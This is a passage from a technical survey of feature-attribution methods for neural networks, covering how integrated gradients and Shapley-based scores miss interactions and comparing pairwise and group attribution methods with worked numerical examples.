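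Opposite kinds of interaction can also receive the same scores. Suppose an alarm has two sensors that each read 0 or 1. If the alarm needs both sensors, its output is x₁·x₂. If either is enough, its output is x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂. When both sensors read 1, IG and the Shapley value give (½, ½) for both designs, even though a failed sensor would silence the first alarm and not affect the second. *InstaSHAP* (2025) states this limit for SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, which cannot distinguish features that need each other from features that duplicate each other. Images contain a lot of duplication. Srinivas and Fleuret note that a bicycle is still recognisable if any one pixel is missing, but much less so if a whole wheel is.

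### Effects that cancel

An interaction can also cancel a feature's own effect and leave a score of zero. For inputs of 0 or 1, the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂ equals the exclusive-or function, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1) the output is 0, and IG gives each feature 1 for its own effect and −1 for its half of the interaction, so the scores are (0, 0). The Shapley values are also (0, 0). But both features matter, since resetting either one to 0 raises the output to 1.

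In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) applied IG with a baseline of zeros to a neural network that represents exclusive-or. The features received the same scores at (0, 0) as at (1, 1), although nothing has changed from the baseline at (0, 0), while two positive effects and a negative interaction cancel out at (1, 1). The network's output was flat around all four inputs, so derivatives taken only at the input would not have revealed the interaction either. Janizek and colleagues also applied IG twice to compute a score for the pair of features, and this score did differ between the two inputs.

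A feature's positive and negative contributions can cancel, leaving it with a score of zero while another feature gets full credit. The function 2·x₁ + x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂ equals 1 at (1, 1), and its IG scores are (1, 0), yet resetting x₂ to 0 would raise the output to 2. The dummy axiom guarantees only that an unused feature scores zero, so an auditor can't take a zero score as proof that the model ignores a feature.

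### Counting what one explanation leaves out

Many such examples exist, as the following count shows. A polynomial of degree at most 3 in ten features has 286 coefficients: 1 constant, 10 of degree 1, 55 of degree 2 and 220 of degree 3. A linear attribution method turns these coefficients into ten scores for one input. Requiring all ten scores to be zero imposes at most ten linear equations on the coefficients, so the polynomials that satisfy them form a space of at least 276 dimensions. By linearity, adding any of these polynomials to a model leaves its scores at that input unchanged.

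The constants make up one of the 276 dimensions, and no one expects an attribution to show them. Most of the rest involves interactions, because only 31 of the 286 monomials contain fewer than two features. The mismatch between the number of coefficients and the number of scores is far greater for images, where the coefficients of degree 2 alone can number in the billions. Srinivas and Fleuret counted the same way for a single linear function in their argument about bias terms.

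A stronger result holds without assuming that the method is linear. For any model F with scores A₁, …, Aₙ at an input where every feature differs from its baseline value, the linear function with slopes Aᵢ/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) has the same scores under gradient times input, IG and the Shapley value. In the running example, F = x₁ + x₁·x₂² has IG scores (8, 12) at (2, 3). The function 4·x₁ + 4·x₂ has the same scores and matches F's output at both the input and the baseline. Since these methods correctly assign any given list of scores to some model without interactions, a single list can't be evidence that features interact.

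Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, blame the linearity axiom for the Shapley value's part in this. They consider a test that adds features in order of their scores and sums the outputs after each addition, so a good ranking raises the output early. For three or more features, they prove that the possible rankings fall into at least two classes, and that any function can be perturbed so that all its best rankings lie in any chosen class while its Shapley values stay the same. They also give two functions of four features for which the Shapley ranking is the best possible, but the Shapley ranking for the sum of the two functions is the worst possible.

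Li and colleagues respond with non-linear methods, which approximate the function as closely as possible by a sum of single-feature contributions. These methods may well produce better rankings, but they can't reveal interactions. They still return the correct scores for a function that is such a sum, so the argument with the linear function applies to them too.

### Combining several methods

An interaction that doesn't show up in one method's scores may show up in another's. For example, removing one feature at a time gives (1, 1) for F = x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), but (½, ½) for G. Both this method and the Shapley value are semivalues, which are weighted averages of a feature's effects when different sets of other features are already at their input values. The weights depend only on the size of the set.

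Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, studies how much one would learn from knowing all semivalues. A function of n features has 2ⁿ − 1 outputs to explain, one for each non-empty set of features at their input values. The semivalues together determine only n² − n + 1 independent combinations of these outputs. With ten features, that is 91 out of 1,023. Fried shows that, for each feature and each group size, the semivalues determine the sum of the pure interactions of that size that include the feature, but not which other features it interacts with.

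Up to three features, this is enough to recover all the outputs. Earlier work had already established that it fails from four features on, and Fried gives an example that amounts to

(x₁ − x₄)·(x₂ − x₃) = x₁·x₂ − x₁·x₃ − x₂·x₄ + x₃·x₄

At the input (1, 1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, each feature takes part in one interaction of +1 and one of −1, so every semivalue assigns zero to all four features. Saliency, gradient times input and IG do the same, because the gradient is zero along the whole line from the baseline to the input. Yet the output is 1 when x₁ and x₂ are at their input values and the other two features are at zero.

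Such a function must rise in some places and fall in others, but it can be the difference between two functions that never fall when a feature rises. For non-negative features, one such pair is the sum of all six pairwise products of x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, and the function 2·x₁·x₂ + 2·x₃·x₄ + x₁·x₄ + x₂·x₃. At (1, 1, 1, 1) both equal 6, and IG and the Shapley value give every feature 1.5 in both, even though x₁ interacts equally with each of the other features in the first function and doesn't interact with x₃ in the second.

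Fried also measures how visible various games are to the semivalues, on a scale from 0 to 1. The classical examples from cooperative game theory, such as sharing the cost of an airport runway, score between 0.90 and 1.00, while a random game scores 0.089. The Shapley value's good record in economics therefore doesn't show that it will work equally well on neural networks, whose interactions may be arranged differently.

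### Scores at many inputs

The counting argument applies only to a single explanation. The IG scores at every input determine the function up to a constant, because by completeness the scores at x add up to F(x) − F(x′). The gradient times input scores do too, although they don't add up to the change in output. At the point a fraction t of the way from the baseline to x, they add up to t times the rate at which the output changes with t. Dividing this sum by t and integrating from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′).

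A user can recover a function from its IG scores by adding them up, but this only returns outputs that the user could have computed without the scores. Gradients provide more information per query than outputs do. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) give an algorithm that provably learns a two-layer ReLU network from its gradients at chosen inputs. The number of gradients it needs does not depend on the number of features. They see this as a risk for companies that want to explain a model's decisions but keep the model secret.

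We can look for interactions by comparing the attributions for inputs that differ in one feature. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, illustrate the problem with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the weather. The model may react more strongly to wind at some temperatures than at others, and the attributions for one day can't show this. If the score for wind changes when we change only the temperature, the two features interact.

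This test works because of a property of sums of single-feature functions. If F = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), then as Butler and colleagues show,

IGᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ)

so each score depends only on the feature's own value. The converse also holds (worked here). If every IG score depends only on its own feature at every input, completeness makes F a constant plus a sum of functions of one feature each. For F = x₁·x₂, the score of x₁ is x₁·x₂/2 and changes with x₂. For G it is x₁²/2 and does not.

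For such sums, IG and the Shapley value are equal, and resetting any set of features to the baseline changes the output by exactly the sum of their scores. *InstaSHAP* proves that SHAP succeeds on every model in a class exactly when no model in the class has interactions. Users therefore have to establish from the model's design, or from tests at many inputs, that it has no interactions, because they can't infer this from the scores.

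### Deletion and insertion tests

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, measure the damage that interactions do by comparing the scores with the effects of adding and removing features. Let F(S) be the output with the features in the set S at their input values and all others at zero, so that F(all) is the output at the input and F(none) the output at the baseline. For scores A₁, …, A_d, the two errors for a set S are

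Insertion error = |F(S) − F(none) − sum of Aᵢ over S|

Deletion error = |F(all) − F(all except S) − sum of Aᵢ over S|

The total error is the sum of these over all 2ᵈ sets. You et al. focus on networks whose prediction is a sum of contributions from single features, but their proofs allow the scores to be any numbers, so the bounds cover every attribution method.

Their simplest case is the product x₁·x₂·…·x_d with all features equal to 1. Removing any non-empty set of features lowers the output from 1 to 0, so scores with no deletion error would have to add up to 1 over every such set. With two features, this would require A₁ = 1, A₂ = 1 and A₁ + A₂ = 1, which can't all hold. The smallest possible total deletion error is then 1, which the IG scores (½, ½) achieve.

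Insertion is easier for this function. The output stays at 0 until the last feature arrives, so if all scores are zero, only the full set has an error, and that error is 1. You and colleagues prove in this way that the total insertion error of a product can always be kept to at most 1. The totals for ten features, calculated here, show that the two tests favour very different scores:

| Score of each of the ten features | Total deletion error | Total insertion error |
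|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 1 |
| 0.1 (IG and the Shapley value) | 511 | 511 |
| 0.2 | 251 | 1,023 |
| 1 (gradient times input) | 4,097 | 5,119 |

Scores that contain no information do best on the insertion test. The lowest possible deletion error is 251, and reaching it requires scores that add up to between about 1.67 and 2, although the output changes by only 1. No method that satisfies completeness can achieve a deletion error below 511.

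To make insertion hard as well, You and colleagues split the features into three equal groups and add the product of all features in the first two groups to the product of all features in the last two. They prove a lower bound on the total error for this function, as they do for deletion on a single product. Each bound is stated as a linear programme, an optimisation problem that a computer can solve for each number of features. The theorems don't establish how fast the bounds grow.

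You et al. solved these programmes for d features, with d between 2 and 20, and fitted curves to the results. The fitted curves are −1.030 + exp(−1.171 + 0.665·d) for the deletion error of a product and 4.778 + exp(1.332 + 0.198·d) for the insertion error of the sum of two products. They conjecture that both errors grow exponentially. They also conjecture similar growth rates when the errors are squared instead of taken as absolute values.

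For the product, a short argument worked here proves the growth. All features play the same role, and averaging a list of scores over all reorderings of the features never increases the total error, so some best list gives every feature the same score a. The total is then the sum of C(d, k)·|1 − k·a| over k = 1, …, d, where C(d, k) is the number of sets of k features. One value of a that makes it smallest is 1 divided by half of d, rounded up, and the minimum is

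C(d, d/2) − 1

with d/2 rounded down if d is odd. This number nearly doubles with each added feature. It is 251 for ten features and 184,755 for twenty, where the fitted curve gives about 185,000.

The growth comes from the number of sets, which doubles with each added feature. The average deletion error per set falls slowly, from 0.245 for ten features to 0.176 for twenty, but nearly a fifth of the output is still a large error.

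For the sum of two products, the insertion bound matters little in practice. Scores of zero give a total error of 2·2^(d/3), or 128 for 18 features, while the fitted curve gives about 139. With six or more features, no other scores give a lower total, because raising the scores reduces the error on the few sets that complete a product and increases it on the many more that don't. The total grows exponentially, but 18 features have 262,144 sets, so the average error is only about 0.0005, and all-zero scores, though uninformative, have no error on almost every set.

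These failures come from products in the function, which are interactions whether or not the features are correlated. You et al. attribute the failures to correlated features, but correlation is a property of the data, and their theorems make no assumption about the data. They are right to stress how simple the functions are. One or two products are enough to cause the failures, whereas a better-known theorem by Bilodeau et al., on attributions that do no better than random guessing, relies on more complicated models.

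### Why scores for groups avoid the bound

Scores for groups of features can represent interactions that separate scores can't. In the insertion test, You and colleagues count a group's score only when all its features are present, and in the deletion test they count it as soon as any of them is missing. For the product of d features, a single group containing all of them, with a score of 1, passes every test exactly. The sum of two products needs two groups that share the middle third of the features, each with a score of 1.

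You et al. prove the same for any polynomial. They collect the terms that involve exactly the same features and give each group of features a score equal to the value of its terms at the input. Both errors are then zero for every set. In the running example, x₁ alone gets 2 and the pair of x₁ and x₂ gets 18. Removing x₂ loses 18, and removing x₁ loses both scores, for a total of 20. Both losses match the true drops.

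Lundstrom and Razaviyayn split a function into pure interactions, and these group scores are the values of those interactions, so the result extends beyond polynomials to every function. But a function of d features can have up to 2ᵈ − 1 pure interactions, more than a million for 20 features, and a person can learn little from a list that long.

*Sum-of-Parts* keeps the list short by changing the model. A trained module picks at most 20 groups for each input, each containing a fifth of the image patches or words, and the original network makes a prediction from each group alone. The new model's prediction is a weighted sum of these predictions, so the groups' contributions add up to it, but they explain the new model and not the original network. The theorem guarantees zero error only if the groups match the interactions in the function, which training for correct predictions does not ensure.

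## Scores for pairs and groups of features, from 2020

One score per feature hides interactions, but scoring every group of features makes a list too long to read. Scoring pairs is a compromise, since ten features form 45 pairs, which fit in a ten-by-ten table. The difficulty is deciding what a pair's score should include and where to count interactions among three or more features.

### Integrated gradients applied twice

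A feature's integrated gradients (IG) score depends on all the input features, so one can apply IG to the score itself. Janizek and colleagues call the result Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the matrix of a function's second derivatives. In Integrated Hessians, the entry Γᵢⱼ is the part of feature i's score that IG attributes to feature j.

To find the formula, differentiate IGᵢ with respect to another feature xⱼ:

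∂IGᵢ/∂xⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∫₀¹ s·∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + s(x − x′)) ds

The factor s appears because a small change in xⱼ moves the point a fraction s along the line by only s times as much. Applying IG means averaging this derivative over the points x′ + t(x − x′) and multiplying by xⱼ − x′ⱼ:

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)·∫₀¹∫₀¹ s·t·∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + st(x − x′)) ds dt

When i and j are the same feature, xᵢ also appears in the factor outside the integral, so the product rule adds a term with the first derivative:

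(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + st(x − x′)) ds dt

Because IG satisfies completeness, each row of the table adds up to that feature's IG score, and the whole table adds up to F(x) − F(x′). If the second derivatives are continuous, Γᵢⱼ equals Γⱼᵢ. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add the two to get one score for the pair, as we do here.

The double integral covers only the straight line that IG already uses. The product u = s·t of two numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 1 has the probability density ln(1/u), which gives a simpler form (worked here):

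Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)·∫₀¹ u·ln(1/u)·∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + u(x − x′)) du

The weight u·ln(1/u) is zero at the baseline and at the input, and largest about 37% of the way along.

For a monomial M of degree d with exponents mᵢ and a baseline of zero, the formulas reduce to

Score of feature i alone = (mᵢ/d)²·M(x)

Score of the pair i, j = 2·(mᵢ/d)·(mⱼ/d)·M(x)

These shares are probabilities. Suppose the monomial is written as a product of d factors, each a single feature, and two factors are drawn at random with replacement. A feature's own share is the probability that both draws give that feature, and a pair's share is the probability that the draws give the two different features. The monomial x₁·x₂² has the factors x₁, x₂ and x₂, so the shares are 1/9 for x₁ alone, 4/9 for x₂ alone and 4/9 for the pair.

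In the running example, F = x₁ + x₁·x₂² at (2, 3), the term x₁·x₂² equals 18 and contributes 2 to the score for x₁, 8 to the score for x₂ and 8 to the score for the pair. The term x₁ adds another 2 to the score for x₁. The scores are therefore 4 for x₁, 8 for x₂ and 8 for the pair, which add up to 20. Adding half of the pair's score to each feature's score gives the IG scores of 8 and 12.

### Why a ReLU network needs softplus

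The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero wherever they exist, so Integrated Hessians gives every pair a score of zero. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1), and the whole rise is an interaction. Only the terms with first derivatives are nonzero, and they give each feature 0.15. Completeness fails too, because the scores add up to 0.31 and omit the 0.69 that comes from the kink, where the slope jumps.

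Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with softplus after training, without changing the weights. Softplus spreads the jump in the derivative over a short stretch of the line, where the second derivative is large. As softplus's parameter α grows, the scores in this example tend to 0.33 for each feature and 0.35 for the pair (calculated for this report), and they add up to 1. With α = 10, the pair's score is already 0.34.

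The previous section compared this function with ReLU(x₁ − ½) + ReLU(x₂ − ½), which has the same IG scores but no interaction. After the replacement, Integrated Hessians gives the two functions different scores, since the second gets ½ for each feature and 0 for the pair.

A larger α keeps the copy closer to the original network, but it also makes the second derivative a taller, narrower spike that evenly spaced points can miss. For a network with one softplus layer and n features, Janizek and colleagues prove that the number of points needed is at most proportional to n·α² divided by the permitted error. In practice they usually needed fewer than 300 points, and often about 50.

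### Experiments with Integrated Hessians

In the exclusive-or network described earlier, both features have an IG score of zero at (1, 1). Integrated Hessians gives each feature 5.48 on its own and −5.48 in each of the two entries for the pair, so each feature's row adds up to its IG score of zero.

Janizek and colleagues then tested whether the method ranks interactions correctly when the right answer is known. They drew ten independent features from a normal distribution and built the label as a weighted sum of 20 pairwise interactions. A three-layer ReLU network learned to predict the label with a correlation above 0.99. They destroyed the interactions one by one, starting with those a method ranked highest, and retrained the network each time, so a good ranking makes the error rise quickly.

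They multiplied the chosen interaction in the label by random noise, because removing the two features would not have been a fair test. In x₁ + x₂ + 0.1·x₃·x₄, for example, removing x₁ and x₂ changes the result far more than removing x₃ and x₄, although only x₃ and x₄ interact.

They repeated the test with five kinds of interaction, including products, maxima and cosines of sums. On all five, Integrated Hessians did better than the methods not based on Shapley values and about as well as two indices that are. This is good evidence that it finds the strongest pairs, but little evidence that the sizes of its scores are right, since halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged. The labels also contained no interactions among three or more features.

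The other applications are harder to check. On the sentence "this movie was not bad", a transformer called DistilBERT predicted a positive review with 98.2% confidence, and a smaller convolutional network predicted a negative one with 97.6%. DistilBERT had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", while the convolutional network had mostly negative interactions. This difference plausibly explains why only DistilBERT got the sentence right, but the evidence is a single example.

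In a model of how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs, trained on 12,362 measurements, the method found a negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin. External data showed the same interaction (p = 0.0002), so the model had learned a real interaction in this case.

### The objection from pure interactions

For x₁·x₂ with a zero baseline, the lottery gives the pair half of the output and each feature a quarter. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn regard the two quarters as a flaw, because x₁·x₂ is a pure interaction and neither feature changes the output by itself. The running example has the same problem, because x₂ gets 8 although changing x₂ alone doesn't change the output.

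They support the objection with a uniqueness theorem about methods that score every group of features, from single features up to the full set. Four axioms allow only one such method:

- Completeness: the scores of all groups add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Null feature: a group scores zero if F does not depend on one of its members.
- Linearity of zero-valued functions: if a group scores zero for G, then adding G to F leaves the group's score for F unchanged.
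- Baseline test for interactions: if F stays constant when only the features in a group vary and all others remain at the baseline, the group scores zero.

The baseline test treats a feature at its baseline value as absent. If a group of features has no effect when all others are absent, any effect it has when others are present should be credited to a larger group. Integrated Hessians fails this test on x₁·x₂ because it gives x₁ a nonzero score of its own, even though x₁ has no effect when x₂ is at its baseline of zero.

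The proof starts with single features and works up to larger groups. Let F_S be the function F with every feature outside the group S fixed at its baseline. The difference F − F_S is zero whenever only features in S vary, so S scores zero for it and must have the same score for F as for F_S. If S is a single feature, F_S depends only on that feature, so by completeness its score is the whole change in F_S. If S is a pair, the two single scores are already known, and by completeness the pair's score is the rest of the change in F_S, which is the interaction given by the earlier pair formula. Larger groups follow in the same way. The scores are the values of the pure interactions at the input, so for the running example they are 2 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 18 for the pair.

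How much the theorem counts against Integrated Hessians depends on how one interprets Γᵢⱼ. Janizek and colleagues interpret it in two ways, as the joint effect of two features on the output and as the explanation of one feature's importance by another. The quarters make sense under the second interpretation. The IG score of x₁ is x₁·x₂/2, which depends equally on x₁ and x₂, so it is reasonable to give x₁ half of that score, a quarter of x₁·x₂. Under the first interpretation the quarters are misleading, because a user would take a quarter for x₁ alone to mean that x₁ affects the output by itself.

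Another drawback of the baseline test is that it evaluates each pair with every other feature absent. In an image classifier with a black baseline, two pixels on a black background will rarely change the output. Most pairs would then score almost zero, and nearly all the credit would go to groups too large to list.

### Applying integrated gradients more often

The procedure can be extended beyond two rounds. Butler and colleagues (2025) built a general theory of higher-order attribution on IG. One can treat the IG score of feature i as an operator, a rule that turns one function into another. For a function that is zero at the baseline, completeness means that the outputs of the n operators add up to the function itself. Applying all of them k times therefore splits the function into nᵏ parts that still add up to it.

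For a monomial, k rounds of IG correspond to k draws in the lottery, and the credit goes to the set of features drawn. For x₁·x₂, three rounds give ⅛ of the credit to each feature alone and ¾ to the pair, while ten rounds give the pair 99.8%. As k grows, the chance of missing any feature of a monomial shrinks to zero, so for every polynomial the scores approach the pure interactions (derived in this report). Repeated IG therefore agrees with the uniqueness theorem in the limit, but each round requires another order of derivatives.

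One can also use a different method for each step. Baniecki and colleagues (2026) call attributions of attributions meta-attributions. In the running example, we can divide the IG scores with the Shapley value instead of IG. The score of x₁ is the function x₁ + x₁·x₂²/3, which equals 8, and the Shapley value gives 3 of that to x₂. The score of x₂ is 2·x₁·x₂²/3, which equals 12, and x₁ gets 6 of that. So x₁ influences x₂'s score twice as much as x₂ influences x₁'s, whereas Integrated Hessians gives 4 in both directions. Both tables are valid, but users need to know which pair of methods produced the one they are reading.

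### Where larger interactions go

The uniqueness theorem applies to methods that score all groups. A method that stops at pairs has to assign an interaction of three features to smaller groups, and the theorem does not determine how. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose two methods for groups of up to k features. Both assign the whole value of a monomial with k or fewer features to the group of those features, so the objection above does not apply to them.

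Augmented Integrated Hessians hands out larger monomials by the lottery, so single features and pairs both get a share. For k = 2, it starts from the pure interactions φ_T of single features and pairs, and applies Integrated Hessians only to what remains:

Score of T = φ_T(F) + IH_T(F − sum of all φ_S with at most 2 features)

Sum of Powers gives larger monomials only to groups of exactly k features, in proportion to the sum of the exponents in each group. If a monomial has degree d and involves p features, with p greater than k, the share of a group T is

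(sum of mᵢ over T) / (d·C(p − 1, k − 1))

where C(p − 1, k − 1) is the number of groups of size k that contain a given feature. Both methods satisfy completeness and linearity, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that each is the only linear method with its rule that also meets their continuity condition for Taylor series.

The same choice arises for two indices from the Shapley family. Shapley–Taylor, which Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal published in 2020, splits a larger interaction equally among its groups of size k. Faith-Shap, published by Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar in 2022, uses the scores whose sums best match the model's outputs when different sets of features are present. With no limit on group size, both reduce to the pure interactions.

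The function F = x₁·x₂ + x₁·x₂·x₃² shows the differences. At (4, 1, 2) with a zero baseline, the two terms equal 4 and 16. The scores in each row below, calculated here for k = 2, add up to 20.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁ and x₂ | x₁ and x₃ | x₂ and x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Augmented Integrated Hessians | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of Powers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
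| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Faith-Shap | −2.67 | −2.67 | −2.67 | 12 | 8 | 8 |

Integrated Hessians gives all three pairs the same score, although only x₁ and x₂ have an interaction of their own. The other methods show this interaction. Sum of Powers also gives more credit to the pairs that contain x₃ because of x₃'s exponent, while Shapley–Taylor scores do not depend on exponents.

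The negative scores in the last row result from the fit, even though the features can only raise the output. The term worth 16 appears only when all three features are present, but pair scores of 8 alone would predict 8 when only two are present. Subtracting 2.67 for each feature present lowers that prediction to 2.67.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest Sum of Powers or Shapley–Taylor for finding strong interactions of one particular size, and the lottery for seeing interactions of all sizes up to k. With Sum of Powers or Shapley–Taylor, a high score for a pair may come entirely from larger groups.

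### A group's interaction or its total effect

In the phrase "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", every adjective is negative, yet Integrated Hessians gives pairs of adjectives positive scores. The reason is saturation: once one adjective has made the review negative, another adds less than it would alone. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, find such scores hard to interpret and propose that "bad" and "awful" together should score negative. Their framework, Archipelago, scores a group by its total effect when all other features are absent:

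Score of S = F(only S at its input values) − F(x′)

For x₁ + x₂ + x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), this gives the pair 3, where the pure interaction is 1.

To choose the groups, Archipelago computes the interaction of each pair of features twice, once with all other features at their input values and once with them at the baseline, and averages the squares. It then merges overlapping pairs, so if x₁ interacts with x₂ and x₂ with x₃, all three form one group. When the groups don't interact with each other, their scores satisfy completeness. If nearly all the features in a network interact, however, merging would leave one group with the whole output. Tsang and colleagues avoid this in their illustrations by keeping only the three or five strongest pairs, but completeness is then not guaranteed.

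They compared each method's scores for phrases with human ratings of the phrases' sentiment, using a BERT language model and only the highest and lowest tenth of the scores. The correlation was 0.84 for Archipelago, 0.74 for IG scores summed over the phrase, 0.29 for Shapley–Taylor and 0.13 for Integrated Hessians. The comparison favours methods that measure totals, because a person who rates "bad, awful" is judging the whole phrase, not how much the second word adds to the first. The high correlation for summed IG scores is consistent with this.

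Tsang and colleagues also argue from an axiom they call set attribution. If a model is a sum of functions of separate groups, each group's score should equal the value of its function. Their counterexample to the other methods is

F = ReLU(x₁ + x₃ + 1) + ReLU(x₂) + 1

They state that Integrated Hessians always gives x₂ a score of zero here because it relies on second derivatives. This overlooks the first-derivative term in a feature's own score. When x₂ goes from 0 to 1, that term gives x₂ a score of 1, the full increase in output that x₂ causes. The example also violates the axiom's condition that each group's function be zero somewhere, since ReLU(x₂) + 1 is never zero.

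The case against Shapley–Taylor is stronger. Suppose x₁ goes from −1 to 1 and x₃ from 0 to 1, so that ReLU(x₁ + x₃ + 1) rises from 0 to 3. Shapley–Taylor gives 2 to x₁, 1 to x₃ and 0 to the pair, whereas set attribution requires a score of 3 for the group. But 0 is correct if the pair's score is meant to measure how far the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones.

Janizek and colleagues reply that Archipelago measures a different quantity, and they prove that its score equals a Shapley value for the whole group when the groups do not interact. This seems the right way to settle the dispute. The two scores can have opposite signs without contradiction, because a total measures how much the group matters, while an interaction measures whether its members depend on each other.

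### What stands in for absent features

All these scores depend on how one removes a feature. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, bring the options together with functional ANOVA, a statistical technique that splits a function into a constant, effects of single features and interactions. The effect of a group is the model's average output with the group's features fixed, minus the effects of all smaller groups inside it. The average can use three different distributions for the remaining features:

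- Baseline: they take fixed baseline values.
- Marginal: they vary as they do in the data, regardless of the group's values.
- Conditional: they vary as they do in data points that share the group's values.

With a fixed baseline, the effects are the pure interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that they also equal the Taylor interactions of Deng and colleagues when the Taylor series represents the model. Taylor series, cooperative games and statistics therefore all lead to the same split.

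The other two choices can change it a lot. The table, calculated for this report, uses two normally distributed features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ½, at the input (1, 1).

| Function | Features removed by | Constant | Each feature | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ | Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁·x₂ | Marginal | ½ | −½ | 1½ |
| x₁·x₂ | Conditional | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| x₁ + x₂ | Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
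| x₁ + x₂ | Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ | Conditional | 0 | 1½ | −1 |

The last row gives an interaction of −1 to a model that only adds its features. Because the features are correlated, each partly predicts the other, and the conditional method counts this overlap as a negative interaction. That is useful for studying the data, but either of the other two methods is a better choice for finding out whether the model itself combines two features. The pure-interaction split is unique only after a method has been chosen.

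### How the number of scores and the cost grow

The number of scores rises steeply with the size of the groups:

| Features | Single features | Groups of up to 2 | Groups of up to 3 | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 175 | 1,023 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 166,750 | about 10³⁰ |
| 10,000 (a small image) | 10,000 | about 50 million | about 167 billion | 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ − 1 |

Computing time also rises, but more for some methods than others. Janizek and colleagues count passes through the network, each taking about as long as one prediction. To score all pairs of n features, Integrated Hessians needs on the order of k·n² passes, where k is the number of points on the line, and the exact Shapley-based indices need on the order of 2ⁿ·n². They timed the methods on 1,000 inputs to a five-layer network. With 500 features, even estimating one Shapley-based index from 200 samples would have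 taken about 1,000 hours, so they did not finish it.

The pure interactions of pairs take comparatively little computation. They require one network output for the baseline, one for each feature and one for each pair. They need no derivatives, so they work on an unmodified ReLU network. Augmented Integrated Hessians takes more computation than the original, because the correction for each pair requires a separate line along which only those two features change from their baseline values. Sum of Powers, as defined, averages over all subsets of the other features, so it cannot be computed exactly for large inputs.

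Using fewer features also saves time. Tsang and colleagues divide an image into segments of similar pixels and treat each segment as one feature that is either present or replaced by black. A few dozen segments form only hundreds of pairs, and a segment is easier for a person to interpret than a pixel. Interactions within a segment become part of its single score, so the division into segments determines which interactions the method can find.

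## Attention, normalisation and altered gradients in transformers

Backpropagation computes a gradient by working from the output back to the input, multiplying by the derivative of each layer in turn. Researchers altered this backward pass to get clearer heatmaps long before anyone applied attribution to transformers.

Some methods that alter the gradient change only the backward pass through a ReLU. The ordinary backward pass lets a signal through if the ReLU's input was positive. A deconvolutional network, or DeconvNet, instead lets through only positive signals, and guided backpropagation applies both conditions. Simonyan and colleagues showed that apart from this step, a DeconvNet computes the ordinary gradient.

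Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT divide a network's output among its neurons, working backwards from the output layer. In LRP, each neuron divides its share, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to weight times activation. DeepLIFT uses the change in each activation from its baseline value instead of the activation itself. Ancona and colleagues proved that both methods are equivalent to gradient times input with the slope of each activation function f replaced by f(z)/z in LRP and by (f(z) − f(z₀))/(z − z₀) in DeepLIFT, where z is the input to f and z₀ is its value when the network receives the baseline.

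| Method | Slope used at an activation |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | the derivative of f at z |
| LRP | f(z)/z |
| DeepLIFT | [f(z) − f(z₀)]/(z − z₀) |

For a ReLU, f(z)/z equals the derivative, so LRP reduces to gradient times input in ReLU networks. LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no bias terms and f(0) = 0, because every z₀ is then zero. In a ReLU network without biases, both therefore also equal integrated gradients (IG). With sigmoid activations, the methods give different results. At z = 0.01, the sigmoid has a slope of 0.25 but f(z)/z is about 50, and Ancona and colleagues found that LRP then concentrated its scores on a few features.

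### Two networks with the same function

The DeepLIFT slope depends on the values inside the network, so it can differ between networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues give this pair:

F = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

G = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1, and both networks then output 0. Both outputs rise from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1).

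In F, the outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its DeepLIFT slope is ½. Both inner ReLUs have a slope of 1, so the scores are 3·½ = 1.5 and −1·½ = −0.5. In G, the outer ReLU's input goes from 0 to 1, so its slope is 1. The input of ReLU(x₁ − 1) goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its slope is ⅔. The scores are 3·⅔ = 2 and −1, which add up to 1, as the scores for F do.

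IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks because the output stays at 0 for the first half of the line. In G, the outer ReLU is off for that half because its input first dips below zero. DeepLIFT uses only the values at the two ends of the line, so it treats this ReLU as fully on.

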